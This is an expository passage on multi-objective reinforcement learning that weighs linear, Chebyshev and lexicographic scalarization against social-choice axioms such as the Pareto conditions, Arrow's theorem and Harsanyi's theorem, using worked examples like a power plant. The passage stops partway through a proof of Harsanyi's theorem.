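# Linear, Chebyshev and lexicographic scalarization of vector rewards, judged by aggregation axioms

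## Vector rewards, policies and Pareto fronts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent learns from several measures of success, which the designer keeps separate instead of combining into one number at the start. When one way of behaving does better than another on some measures and worse on others, the designer needs a rule for deciding which is better overall, a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids. The rule might take a weighted sum of the measures, use only the measure that has fallen furthest short of its ideal, or put the measures in a strict order of priority. Economists who study voting face a similar problem, since an election also turns many rankings into one, and their conditions for a reasonable procedure apply to these rules with little change.

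### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement learning *agent* is a program that makes decisions in steps. At each step it observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better. The environment then moves to its next state. For an agent that runs a dam, the state would include the water level and the season, the action would be how far to open the gates, and the reward might be the electricity generated that day. The standard formal model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a rule that assigns the rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

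The agent's target is total reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the *discount factor*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The *return* of one run is then

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. Researchers often omit discounting for tasks that stop after a fixed number of steps. One run of a task from start to finish is an *episode*.

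A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one randomises. The environment can be random too, so even a deterministic policy can earn different returns in different episodes. A policy's *value* is its expected return, $V^\pi = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \pi]$, averaged over the possible starting states as well. With a single reward, values are single numbers, so any two policies can be compared. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) recall in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a discounted single-reward problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This guarantee no longer holds with several objectives and an arbitrary rule for combining them.

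### One reward per objective

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir problem in which farmers downstream need irrigation water in the growing season, people on the shore need the lake low enough not to flood, and the power plant needs flow. Storing water for the summer raises the risk of a flood. Engineers usually combine these objectives into one reward, with a large penalty for a flood and smaller ones for unmet irrigation demand. They then train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the penalties until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind because the designer sees only the results of the few penalty settings that were tried.

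The *multi-objective Markov decision process* postpones the pricing. It differs from the ordinary kind in one respect: the reward at each step is a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ with one number per objective. Returns add up objective by objective, and the value of a policy becomes a *value vector*,

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] = (V_1^\pi, \dots, V_n^\pi).$$

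This definition does not require the objectives to share a unit, so the same vector can include megawatt-hours and days of flooding. But with vector rewards, policies no longer have a single ranking from worst to best.

Suppose an operator scores a plant's controller from 0 to 10 each on output and clean water, and the controller has three deterministic policies. Policy A runs the plant at full capacity and pollutes the river, so its value vector is (10, 0). Policy B keeps the river clean but produces nothing, so its value vector is (0, 10). Policy C runs the plant at reduced capacity and treats some of the waste, so its value vector is (4, 4). Each policy earns the same scores in every episode, so its return equals its value vector. A mining example in Roijers and colleagues has the same structure, with one site that yields only the first mineral, another that yields only the second, and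 a third, poorer site that yields some of both.

### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons between vectors need no weighing at all. One value vector *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V} \succ_P \mathbf{V}' \iff V_i \ge V_i' \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } V_j > V_j' \text{ for some } j.$$

If the plant had another policy worth (3, 4), C would dominate it because C gives the same clean water and more output. An operator who wants both clean water and output would have no reason to keep that policy.

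None of the policies A, B and C dominates another. A scores 10 on output and 0 on water, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. A is better than B and C on output but worse than both on water, and C is better than B on output but worse on water.

The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. Here it contains all three, but C is on it only as long as the operator restricts the controller to deterministic policies. A stochastic policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode and then follows A or B has the value vector (5, 5), which dominates C's (4, 4).

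### The weak and strong Pareto conditions

To choose among policies on the front, the operator needs a ranking that goes beyond dominance. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one, a ranking compares every pair of options and allows ties. It is also transitive, meaning that if $x$ is at least as good as $y$, and $y$ at least as good as $z$, then $x$ is at least as good as $z$.

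Two conditions connect such a ranking with the scores on the separate objectives.

- The *weak Pareto condition* requires that if one policy is strictly better than another on every objective, it ranks strictly higher.
- The *strong Pareto condition* requires that if one policy is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, it ranks strictly higher. In other words, a policy must rank above whatever it dominates.

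The weak version is one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it for people instead of objectives. If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ordering must rank them the same way. In the multi-objective literature, Roijers and colleagues call a rule that meets the strong version "strictly monotonically increasing". They regard this as a minimal requirement that only a very unnatural notion of reward would violate.

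Any ranking that satisfies the strong condition also satisfies the weak one, because being better on everything is a case of dominance. The reverse is not true, because the weak condition does not cover pairs that tie on some objective. For example, the strong condition requires (4, 9) to rank above (4, 4). The weak condition does not apply to this pair because output is equal, so it permits a tie or even the opposite order. Ranking policies by the lower of their two scores satisfies the weak condition but violates the strong one on this pair.

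Under the strong condition, a top-ranked policy always lies on the Pareto front, because any available policy that dominated it would rank higher. The weak condition alone guarantees only that no available policy beats the top-ranked one on every objective at once. When (4, 4) and (4, 9) tie for first place, an algorithm could return (4, 4) and be correct by its own ranking, even though (4, 9) offers five more points of clean water and the same score on the other objective.

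### Three ways to rank value vectors

A *scalarization* is a function that turns a value vector into one number, so that policies can be ranked. Many authors call it a utility function. More loosely, a scalarization is any rule that turns value vectors into a single ranking.

*Linear scalarization* ranks policies by a weighted sum of the objectives, where larger is better:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i w_i V_i.$$

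Each weight $w_i$ sets how much one unit of objective $i$ contributes to the sum. In the mining example, the weights are the prices per kilo of the minerals, and the sum is the money the mine earns. By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, but multiplying them all by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

*Chebyshev scalarization* ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an *ideal point* $\mathbf{z}$, a reference vector at least as good as the best available score on every objective. Here smaller is better:

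$$f_{\text{Cheb}}(\mathbf{V}) = \max_i \, w_i (z_i - V_i).$$

For the plant, the natural ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. The formula has several versions. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, minimise it, as here. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, puts a minus sign in front so that larger is better. Both take the absolute value of each gap, which makes no difference as long as the reference vector is ideal.

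A *lexicographic order* ranks policies by the first objective and uses each later objective only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second:

$$\mathbf{V} \succ_{\text{lex}} \mathbf{V}' \iff V_k > V_k' \text{ at the first } k \text{ where } V_k \ne V_k'.$$

Lexicographic scalarization is a scalarization only in the loose sense, because it defines a ranking directly, without producing a number. The designer specifies the order of the objectives but no weights. The three rules do not all rank the same policy first among A, B and C.

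### Averaging first or scalarizing first

All three formulas above take a value vector, which is already an average over episodes. That hides a choice. The designer can average the returns on each objective and then scalarize, or can scalarize the returns of each episode and then average the results. The first order gives the *scalarised expected return* and the second the *expected scalarised return*:

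$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. In a version with invented numbers, one route to work always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 15 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth, for an average of 24. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days make up for late ones, so only the average matters and the second route is better. If the employer is strict and fines anyone whose journey takes more than 45 minutes, the second route leads to a fine about once a week. A planner who applied the fine to the average journey would predict no fines and recommend the wrong route. The strict employer's case therefore requires the expected scalarised return, which applies the fine to each journey before averaging.

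The same applies even more strongly to a patient choosing a treatment, who will go through it only once. A treatment that cures half of those who take it and cripples the other half may have a tolerable average outcome, but no patient experiences that average. The relevant measure is how good each possible outcome would be for that patient, weighted by its probability. Felten and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which cancer detection calls for scalarizing each episode and repeated investments call for averaging first.

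For linear rules, averaging before or after scalarizing gives the same result, because expectation is linear: $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i w_i G_i] = \sum_i w_i \mathbb{E}[G_i]$. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on non-linear multi-objective learning, says that expectation and scalarization "no longer commute" for other rules. In the plant example, the coin-tossing policy follows A or B with equal chance, and we can score it by the Chebyshev rule with ideal point (10, 10) and both weights equal to 1. Averaging first gives (5, 5), whose largest shortfall is 5, so the coin beats policy C, whose largest shortfall is 6. If we scalarize first, C wins, because every episode of the coin policy ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), with a shortfall of 10. The linear rule with the same weights gives the coin a total of 10 either way.

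A lexicographic order alone does not assign each episode a number that could be averaged. Rodriguez-Soto therefore describes it as a comparison of value vectors, which places it among the rules that average first.

There is a third possibility, which is to scalarize the reward at every step and add up the results. It is what single-objective methods do by default, and for non-linear rules it can go badly astray. Roijers and colleagues give a two-step case with ideal point (3, 3) and weights of one half. The agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), for a total of exactly (3, 3), so the Chebyshev score of the whole episode is a perfect 0. Scored step by step, the same episode comes to −3.03. (The odd hundredths come from a small extra term in their version of the formula, which they write so that larger is better.)

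Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) tried all three orders on one problem in *It's a matter of timescale*. Three workers of different skill rotate over 30 days among three jobs that expose them to a toxin, and each worker's dose is a separate objective. The harm from a dose follows an S-shaped curve. When the agent scored each month as a whole and then averaged, it learned to keep switching the workers, so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near the danger threshold. When it averaged over months first, it protected only the two more experienced workers. When it scored each day separately, it mostly kept workers in the jobs that suited their skills. The experiment is only suggestive about the criteria themselves, because each was tested with its own learning algorithm and three random seeds, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms.

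Most work in the field averages returns before scalarising them, partly for a technical reason. Standard algorithms split the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which requires returns to be additive. A non-linear rule applied to whole episodes breaks this split, because the best next move can depend on what the agent has already collected. At the same junction, the commuter with the strict employer should take a different turning at minute 40 than at minute 10. The agent then has to include its running totals in the state, which makes the problem larger and slower to solve. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues called the expected scalarised return badly understudied, and Rodriguez-Soto repeated the complaint in 2026.

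## Arrow's theorem when the voters are objectives

The Pareto conditions don't settle the choice between policy A, worth (10, 0), and policy C, worth (4, 4), so making it requires another principle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out a few mild requirements for a rule that combines many people's rankings into one, and proved that no rule meets them all. His proof doesn't require the rankings to come from people. Policies can also be ranked by their scores on each objective, so objectives can replace voters and policies can replace candidates.

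In Arrow's theorem, the aggregation rule takes only each voter's ranking as input. For the plant, the ranking by output is A, C, B and the ranking by clean water is B, C, A. A's six-point lead over C on output is not part of the input.

### The five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions. For objectives they read as follows.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that the objectives could produce. Three policies have 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three objectives have 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
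- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- *Weak Pareto*: a policy that is strictly better on every objective ranks strictly higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall ranking of two policies depends only on how each objective ranks those two.
- *No dictatorial objective*: there is no objective whose strict preference always settles the overall ranking.

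Arrow's theorem is that with three or more policies, no rule satisfies all five.

Majority voting among the objectives can violate transitivity by producing a cycle. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, X, Y and Z, which rank from best to worst X, Y, Z on speed, Y, Z, X on safety and Z, X, Y on cost. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three objectives.

Borda counting, which awards points for each place in a ranking, avoids cycles but violates independence. Suppose three objectives rank four policies, with four points for first place and one for last. If the first objective ranks them W, X, Y, Z and the other two rank them X, W, Y, Z, then X wins with 11 points to W's 10. If X then falls to last place on the first objective, it drops to 9 points and W wins with 10, although every objective still ranks W and X in the same order.

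### Why one objective ends up in charge

The argument is short when there are two objectives and the rule satisfies the strong Pareto condition. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that under independence and strong Pareto, the names of the policies don't matter. If two pairs of policies have the same pattern of scores, the rule must rank both pairs the same way.

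When only rankings count, every pair in which one policy is ahead on output and the other on clean water has the same pattern, so the rule must decide them all for output, decide them all for water, or call them all ties. They can't all be ties, because (9, 0) would then tie with (4, 4), and (4, 4) with (10, 1), so by transitivity (9, 0) would tie with (10, 1), which is better on both objectives. One objective therefore decides every conflict, which makes it a dictator.

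*Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001), a handbook chapter, gives a geometric proof of Arrow's theorem that works for any number of objectives and needs only the weak form of the Pareto axiom. The proof starts from numerical scores but lets the aggregation rule use only their order on each objective, so any change of scores that preserves those orders must leave the overall ranking unchanged.

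1. Adding a constant to all the scores on one objective preserves their order. So only the differences between two policies' scores can matter.
2. Collect all the vectors of differences that count as an improvement or at least as no loss. By weak Pareto, this set contains every vector whose entries are all positive. It also contains the sum of any two of its members. With some technical care, it follows that the set is essentially convex, with the zero vector on its boundary. A flat surface through zero then has the whole set on one side, and the direction at right angles to that surface supplies weights. None of the weights is negative, at least one is positive, and a policy with a higher weighted sum ranks higher.
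3. Suppose two weights were positive, say one half each. A's weighted sum is 5 and C's is 4, so A ranks higher. Halving all the output scores preserves their order but turns the two vectors into (5, 0) and (2, 4), with sums of 2.5 and 3, so C ranks higher. That is a contradiction. A similar rescaling defeats any two positive weights, which leaves only one, and its objective is the dictator.

Ranking the plant's policies by output alone would satisfy weak Pareto but not strong Pareto. Strong Pareto requires the rule to combine the remaining objectives when policies have equal output, and the theorem applies again to those objectives. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that repeating the argument gives a fixed hierarchy over some of the objectives. Under strong Pareto, the hierarchy must include all of them, because leaving one out would let a policy tie with another that it dominates. So a rule that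 uses only rankings and satisfies independence and strong Pareto must be a lexicographic order. With $n$ objectives there are $n!$ such orders, one for each order of priority.

### Which conditions suit objectives

Weak Pareto carries over best. If the operator has listed everything that matters, there is no reason to rank a policy higher when it is worse on every objective. But if nobody scores a plant on noise, a policy could be better on both listed objectives and still worse overall. In the human case, d'Aspremont and Gevers advise the evaluator to check that the process represents everyone the decision might affect.

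A complete and transitive ranking is natural for an agent that has to maximise something. If the robot's routes form a cycle, another route beats whichever one it takes. A weaker requirement is that strict preferences be transitive, while ties need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Allan Gibbard's finding that only oligarchies then meet Arrow's other conditions. In an oligarchy, a fixed group gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto a strict preference the other way. This is unattractive for people, but one such rule is familiar for objectives. It treats two policies as tied unless one dominates the other, which gives every objective a veto. Ties are not transitive under this rule, since A ties with both C and a policy worth (3, 4), yet C dominates that policy. Software that computes the whole Pareto front and leaves the choice to a person works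 this way, so it meets Arrow's other conditions only by putting off the decision.

One reason to require independence in elections is to prevent strategic voting. Under Borda counting, a voter who wants W to win can put X last on purpose. This reason usually doesn't apply to objectives such as output and clean water, because their scores normally come from measurement. The practical reason for independence is stronger for objectives than for people. Under independence, the ranking of A and C stays the same when training produces another policy, so an algorithm can compare two policies without knowing what else is available.

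Of Arrow's conditions, the ban on dictators changes meaning most when the voters are objectives. Dictatorship is unfair to people, but objectives can't be treated unfairly. The remaining objection is that the smallest gain on the dictatorial objective outweighs any loss on the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the objective, and a designer might want it for safety. Arrow's definition also covers harmless and accidental cases. Suppose the operator scores the plant on output, revenue and clean water, and decides by majority. If revenue always rises and falls with output, the majority always agrees with output, which makes output formally a dictator even though the operator has only counted the same thing twice.

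### Whether the theorem applies to objectives at all

Arrow required an unrestricted domain because people choose a voting procedure before they know how anyone will vote. Critics doubt that this reason applies to criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that the philosopher Susan Hurley raised about moral values, which is that a person can rank the same options in different ways, but a criterion cannot "change its mind". Once the engineering of the plant is settled, A's output can only be 10. If only one combination of rankings can occur, the rule doesn't need to handle 2,197 of them. Independence then has no effect, because it only restricts how the results for different combinations are related.

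One answer to Hurley's point is that designers often pick the rule before training, when the policies' values are still unknown, and the same software may serve a dam one month and a power plant the next. Another is that some versions of the theorem need only a single combination of rankings. They replace independence with a neutrality condition, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the objectives rank both pairs in the same pattern. Samuelson ridiculed this condition when applied to people, because it excludes facts that are not in the rankings, such as who is rich and who is poor. That objection has little force against a scalarization, because its only input is the value vector. Since a scalarization also ranks every vector that could arise, Hurley's point does not exempt it from the theorem.

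Engineers have had a similar argument about choosing between designs by cost, weight and strength, and the encyclopedia cites work on both sides. Those who think Arrow's theorem has little bearing on design point out that engineers openly compare degrees of preference across criteria, which Arrow's voters cannot do. A correct but incomplete reply is that this conflates two problems. The first is measurement, in which a designer already has an overall ranking and wants weights that reproduce it. Arrow's theorem does not apply to that problem, but it does apply to the second, aggregation, in which a designer has only the separate scores and wants an overall ranking from them. Multi-objective learning includes both, since fitting weights to a user's past choices is measurement and fixing a formula in advance is aggregation.

 
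But the aggregation problem itself changes once scores on different objectives can be compared.

### What the numbers are allowed to mean

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that the input consists of numerical scores, with a separate condition determining which features of the numbers count. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) explains this condition by sorting all possible tables of scores into groups that carry the same information. The rule must give the same ranking for every table in a group. A statement about the scores is meaningful only if it is true of every table in the group or of none. For example, if stretching each objective's scores separately leaves the information unchanged, "C does better on water than on output" is meaningless because it is true in some equivalent tables and false in others.

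d'Aspremont and Gevers work with several such *invariance conditions*. Five matter here. In the table, $V_i$ is a score on objective $i$, and the multipliers $b$ and $b_i$ are positive.

| Information | Changes to the scores that must not affect the ranking | What the rule can use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any increasing function, a separate one for each objective | Which policy is better on a given objective |
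| Cardinal, not comparable | $V_i \to a_i + b_i V_i$ | Also the relative size of two gains on the same objective |
| Unit-comparable | $V_i \to a_i + b V_i$ | Also the relative size of gains on different objectives |
| Level-comparable | Any increasing function, the same one for all objectives | Which objective is faring worse |
| Fully comparable | $V_i \to a + b V_i$ | Both levels and gains |

Temperature is measured on a cardinal scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero point and the size of a degree, but a rise twice as large as another stays twice as large.

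### Why better measurement does not help by itself

D'Aspremont and Gevers, following Sen, show that under independence, cardinal scores do not escape Arrow's theorem, even though they contain much more than a ranking. Independence requires the rule to compare two policies using only their two scores on each objective. These give one gap per objective, and with no other gap on the same scale to compare it with, the rule cannot tell whether that gap is large or small.

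In the plant example, policies A and C have output and water scores of (10, 0) and (4, 4). Subtracting 4 from each output score, dividing the result by 6, and multiplying each water score by 25 turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 100), which seem to favor C overwhelmingly. Other permitted changes give (100, 0) and (0, 1), which seem to favor A just as strongly. The rule must rank A and C the same way in every case, so it cannot use the sizes of the gaps, and Arrow's theorem again implies a dictator. Policy B, whose output is 0, would provide a second gap in output to compare with the first, since A's lead over C is 1.5 times C's lead over B. But independence forbids the rule to use B when it compares A with C.

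d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their handbook chapter that if a ranking of score vectors treats all objectives alike and the scores are not comparable, all vectors tie.

A fixed zero does offer a way out. Suppose all scores are positive and zero has a real meaning, as it does for energy or money, while each objective keeps its own arbitrary unit. The same chapter shows that a continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto must then use a product,

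$$\prod_i V_i^{w_i},$$

with positive exponents $w_i$. (*Continuous* means that tiny changes in the scores cannot make the ranking jump.) With equal exponents, (10, 1) scores 10 and (4, 4) scores 16. Doubling every output score doubles both products and leaves their order unchanged. This is the rule that John Nash proposed for bargaining. It does not extend to costs, penalties or other objectives whose scores can fall to zero or below, and these are common in reinforcement learning.

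### When gains are comparable: the sum

Now suppose that a one-point gain in output is as large as a one-point gain in clean water. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the plain sum of the scores is then the only rule that satisfies four conditions: independence, strong Pareto, unit comparability and *anonymity*, which means that swapping the objectives' scores makes no difference.

Their proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, first shows that vectors with equal sums tie. For example, (7, 1) and (3, 5) both add up to 8. Anonymity lets us reorder the scores within each vector without changing the ranking, so we can put them in increasing order as (1, 7) and (3, 5). Unit comparability lets us subtract the same amount from both policies' scores on any one objective, again without changing the ranking. Subtracting 1 from the first entries and 5 from the second leaves (0, 2) and (2,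 0). These contain the same numbers in a different order, so they tie by anonymity, and the original vectors must tie too. If one policy has a larger sum, we can lower all its scores equally until the sums match. The lowered version then ties with the other policy, and the original ranks above the lowered version by Pareto, so it also ranks above the other policy.

Anonymity treats voters as equal citizens, but it has little appeal for objectives, because there is no reason a megawatt-hour should count exactly as much as a milligram of pollutant. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if anonymity is dropped, a ranking of score vectors that satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and unit comparability must be a weighted sum with positive weights, which is linear scalarization. Their result does not determine the weights, which act as exchange rates between the objectives. If the operator starts to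 record pollution in grams instead of milligrams, the weight on pollution must be multiplied by 1,000 to keep the ranking the same. Linear scalarization avoids Arrow's theorem because the designer supplies, in the weights, a comparison that the separate scores do not contain.

Unit comparability also makes the sum insensitive to how evenly the scores are spread. Each objective's zero can move freely, so saying that water is doing badly and output well is meaningless. The sum ranks A above C, by 10 to 8, although A's water score is the lowest on the scale.

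### When levels are comparable: leximin

If score levels can be compared across objectives but the sizes of gains cannot, a different ranking results. *Leximin* compares two policies by their lowest scores, regardless of which objectives have them. If those are equal, it compares the next lowest, and so on. It ranks C above A because C's lowest score is 4 and A's is 0, and it ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4). *Maximin* compares only the lowest scores, so it ties (4, 9) and (4, 4). Chebyshev scalarization is exactly maximin when all objectives have the same weight and the same ideal score, because the lowest score then has the largest shortfall.

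d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise leximin by independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, level comparability and two further conditions. *Separability* says that objectives on which the options score the same do not affect the ranking. *Minimal equity* only excludes leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which starts from the highest score.

The main step concerns two policies that differ on just two objectives, where one objective is worse off than the other under both policies. For example, (3, 4) is one point better than (2, 100) on the worse-off objective and 96 points worse on the other. An increasing function can map 2, 3, 4 and 100 to 0, 98, 99 and 100, so the choice becomes (98, 99) against (0, 100). Under level comparability alone, the rule must decide both choices the same way. Most people would choose (98, 99) over (0, 100), but a rule that does so must also choose (3, 4) over (2,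 100). More generally, such a rule must either always favor the worse-off objective or always favor the better-off one. Minimal equity rules out the latter, and leximin follows.

The 1977 paper sets the two rules side by side:

| Condition | Sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Used to characterise it | Used to characterise it |
| Strong Pareto | Used to characterise it | Used to characterise it |
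| Anonymity | Used to characterise it | Used to characterise it |
| Separability | Satisfied | Used to characterise it |
| Minimal equity | Satisfied | Used to characterise it |
| Unit comparability | Used to characterise it | Violated |
| Level comparability | Violated | Used to characterise it |

The rules differ only in the last two rows, so a designer who accepts the other conditions can choose a rule based on what the scores mean. Gains are comparable if the scores are costs in euros, but if they are safety grades on a common scale, levels may be comparable while gains are not.

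*A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) instead traces the difference between the sum and maximin to how they handle uncertainty, since both satisfy the same four basic conditions for choosing an option. Suppose policy D scores (10, 0) in wet years and (0, 10) in dry years, while C scores (4, 4) in both. Maximin chooses C in either kind of year, but if both kinds are equally likely, it chooses D on the averages, just as the Chebyshev rule preferred the coin toss to C when averaging came first. With the sum, an option chosen in both cases is also chosen on average. But the sum fails a different test, which replaces the average with the worst score on each objective. It chooses D in wet years and in dry years, but chooses C on the worst scores because D's are (0, 0).

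Scores that are comparable in both levels and gains allow more rules. The handbook chapter reports that with three or more objectives, separability, strong Pareto and a mild symmetry condition leave only leximin, leximax and rules that follow a weighted sum except perhaps when the sums are equal. Dropping separability allows intermediate rules, such as one that weights the lower score by two thirds and the higher score by one third. That rule gives C a 4 and A about 3.3.

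Common grades are another possibility. Suppose the operator can grade each policy as good, acceptable or poor on every objective, and each grade means the same thing across objectives. Ranking policies by their median grade then satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of objectives is odd and at least three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a closely related impossibility returns if the grade thresholds may vary between voters. "Acceptable" water would therefore have to be as good, in some agreed sense, as "acceptable" output.

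### Rescaling by range, and what it costs

A designer who has no exchange rates can try to get them from the options themselves. The usual method gives each objective's worst available score a 0 and its best a 1, and places the rest in proportion:

$$\tilde V_i = \frac{V_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}.$$

The rule then adds the rescaled scores. Economists call this rule *relative utilitarianism*. The units and zeros of the original scores do not affect the result, because the rescaling removes them.

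Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions when the options include lotteries. They mainly weaken independence, dropping the requirement that the ranking ignore how strong preferences are. Their opening quotation gives the reason, which is that evidence of a strong preference between two options has to come from comparing both with other options. Karni and Weymark (2024) count six axiomatisations of the rule between 1998 and 2021 and add their own, which combines Harsanyi's conditions for social choice under risk with a principle of impartiality.

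In the plant example, if only A and C are available, their rescaled vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they tie. Suppose we add a policy worth (0, 0), which scores no higher than A or C on either objective. The output range now runs from 0 to 10 and the water range from 0 to 4, so A gets 1 + 0 = 1 and C gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If we then add B, worth (0, 10), the water range grows to 10, C falls to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and A overtakes it. The ranking of A and C has changed twice, although their original reward vectors have stayed the same. Arrow had objected that, under this method, an option everyone considers worst could change the order at the top.

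This could be dangerous for a learning agent. Suppose another policy spills toxic waste and scores −90 for water. The water range becomes 100 points wide, and C's 4-point lead over A on water shrinks to 0.04, compared with A's lead of 0.6 on output. Ordinary pollution counts for less simply because a disastrous policy is available. The ranges would also shift during training, as the agent discovers better and worse policies.

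A weaker form of independence survives. In a related characterisation by Dhillon, which d'Aspremont and Gevers restate, the ranking may not depend on redundant options, meaning those whose scores a lottery over the other options already provides. A coin toss between A and B is redundant. Its value of (5, 5) lies inside the existing ranges, so adding it does not change how the other options rank. Under Borda counting, adding a redundant option can change the ranking. Borda counting also cannot handle an infinite set of options, which an agent has once it may randomise.

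Another rule rescales the scores in the same way but ranks options by their lowest rescaled score instead of the sum. When A, B and C are available, C ranks first because its lowest score is 0.4, while the lowest score of both A and B is 0. When only A and C are available, they tie, so this rule also violates independence.

The instability disappears and independence holds again if the designer fixes the ranges in advance, using the worst and best conceivable scores instead of the worst and best available ones. d'Aspremont and Gevers make a similar point in defence of the rule, for the case where the options always include the worst outcome imaginable for everyone. But dividing each objective by a constant range gives it a constant weight, so the result is ordinary linear scalarization, and the designer has chosen the exchange rates by choosing the ranges.

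## The case for adding objectives with fixed weights

A weighted sum applies the same exchange rates everywhere, so a point of clean water is worth the same amount of output whether the river is pristine or nearly dead. A designer might reasonably want the rate to vary. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum by assuming that only gains are comparable, so their result won't persuade a designer who thinks levels matter too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived the sum from assumptions about risk instead. His argument is the strongest for linear scalarization because reinforcement learning already makes most of those assumptions.

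### Ranking lotteries

In a random environment, choosing a policy means choosing how likely each outcome of the episode is. Decision theorists call a list of outcomes with a probability for each a *lottery*. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed axioms for ranking lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms, roughly as follows.

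- *Completeness*: the ranking compares every pair of lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: the ranking is transitive, as Arrow also required.
- *Mixture independence*: if $p$ is better than $q$, it stays better after we mix the same chance of a third lottery $r$ into both.
- *Continuity*: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ better than $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

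Most authors call the third axiom "independence", which is easily confused with Arrow's condition. The reasoning behind it is that if a coin toss leads to $r$, the choice between $p$ and $q$ makes no difference, and if it doesn't, $r$ can no longer occur. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, outweighs everything else.

A ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a *utility* function $u$ on outcomes such that better lotteries have higher expected utility:

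$$U(p) = \sum_k p_k \, u(x_k).$$

The probabilities also determine the scale. Suppose a biologist who cares only about the river scores a dead river 0 and a clean one 10. If she finds a half-clean river exactly as good as a 70% chance of a clean one and a 30% chance of a dead one, then the half-clean river scores 7. She could choose a different zero and unit, but the half-clean river would still score seven tenths of the way from dead to clean.

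### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises, which for objectives read as follows.

1. The ranking of lotteries on each separate objective satisfies the four axioms.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
3. If two lotteries tie on every objective, they tie overall. This is *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that the overall value of any lottery is a weighted sum of its values on the objectives, plus a constant. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the result for reinforcement learning, where the lotteries come from following a policy from some starting state:

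$$V_{\text{overall}}(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p).$$

The first premise barely restricts a designer, because the value of a policy on an objective is usually an expected return, and ranking policies by expected return satisfies the axioms. The premise fails only for unusual objectives, such as the average return over the worst tenth of episodes.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using the example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for the power plant. Let $W$ be overall utility, with $W(0,0) = 0$.

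1. Compare two coin tosses. One leads to (4, 4) or (0, 0), the other to (4, 0) or (0, 4). Both average 2 on output and 2 on water, so they tie on each objective and, by Pareto indifference, overall.
2. Because the overall ranking satisfies the axioms, the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes. So $W(4,4) + W(0,0) = W(4,0) + W(0,4)$. The first term is therefore the sum of a part for output and a part for water.
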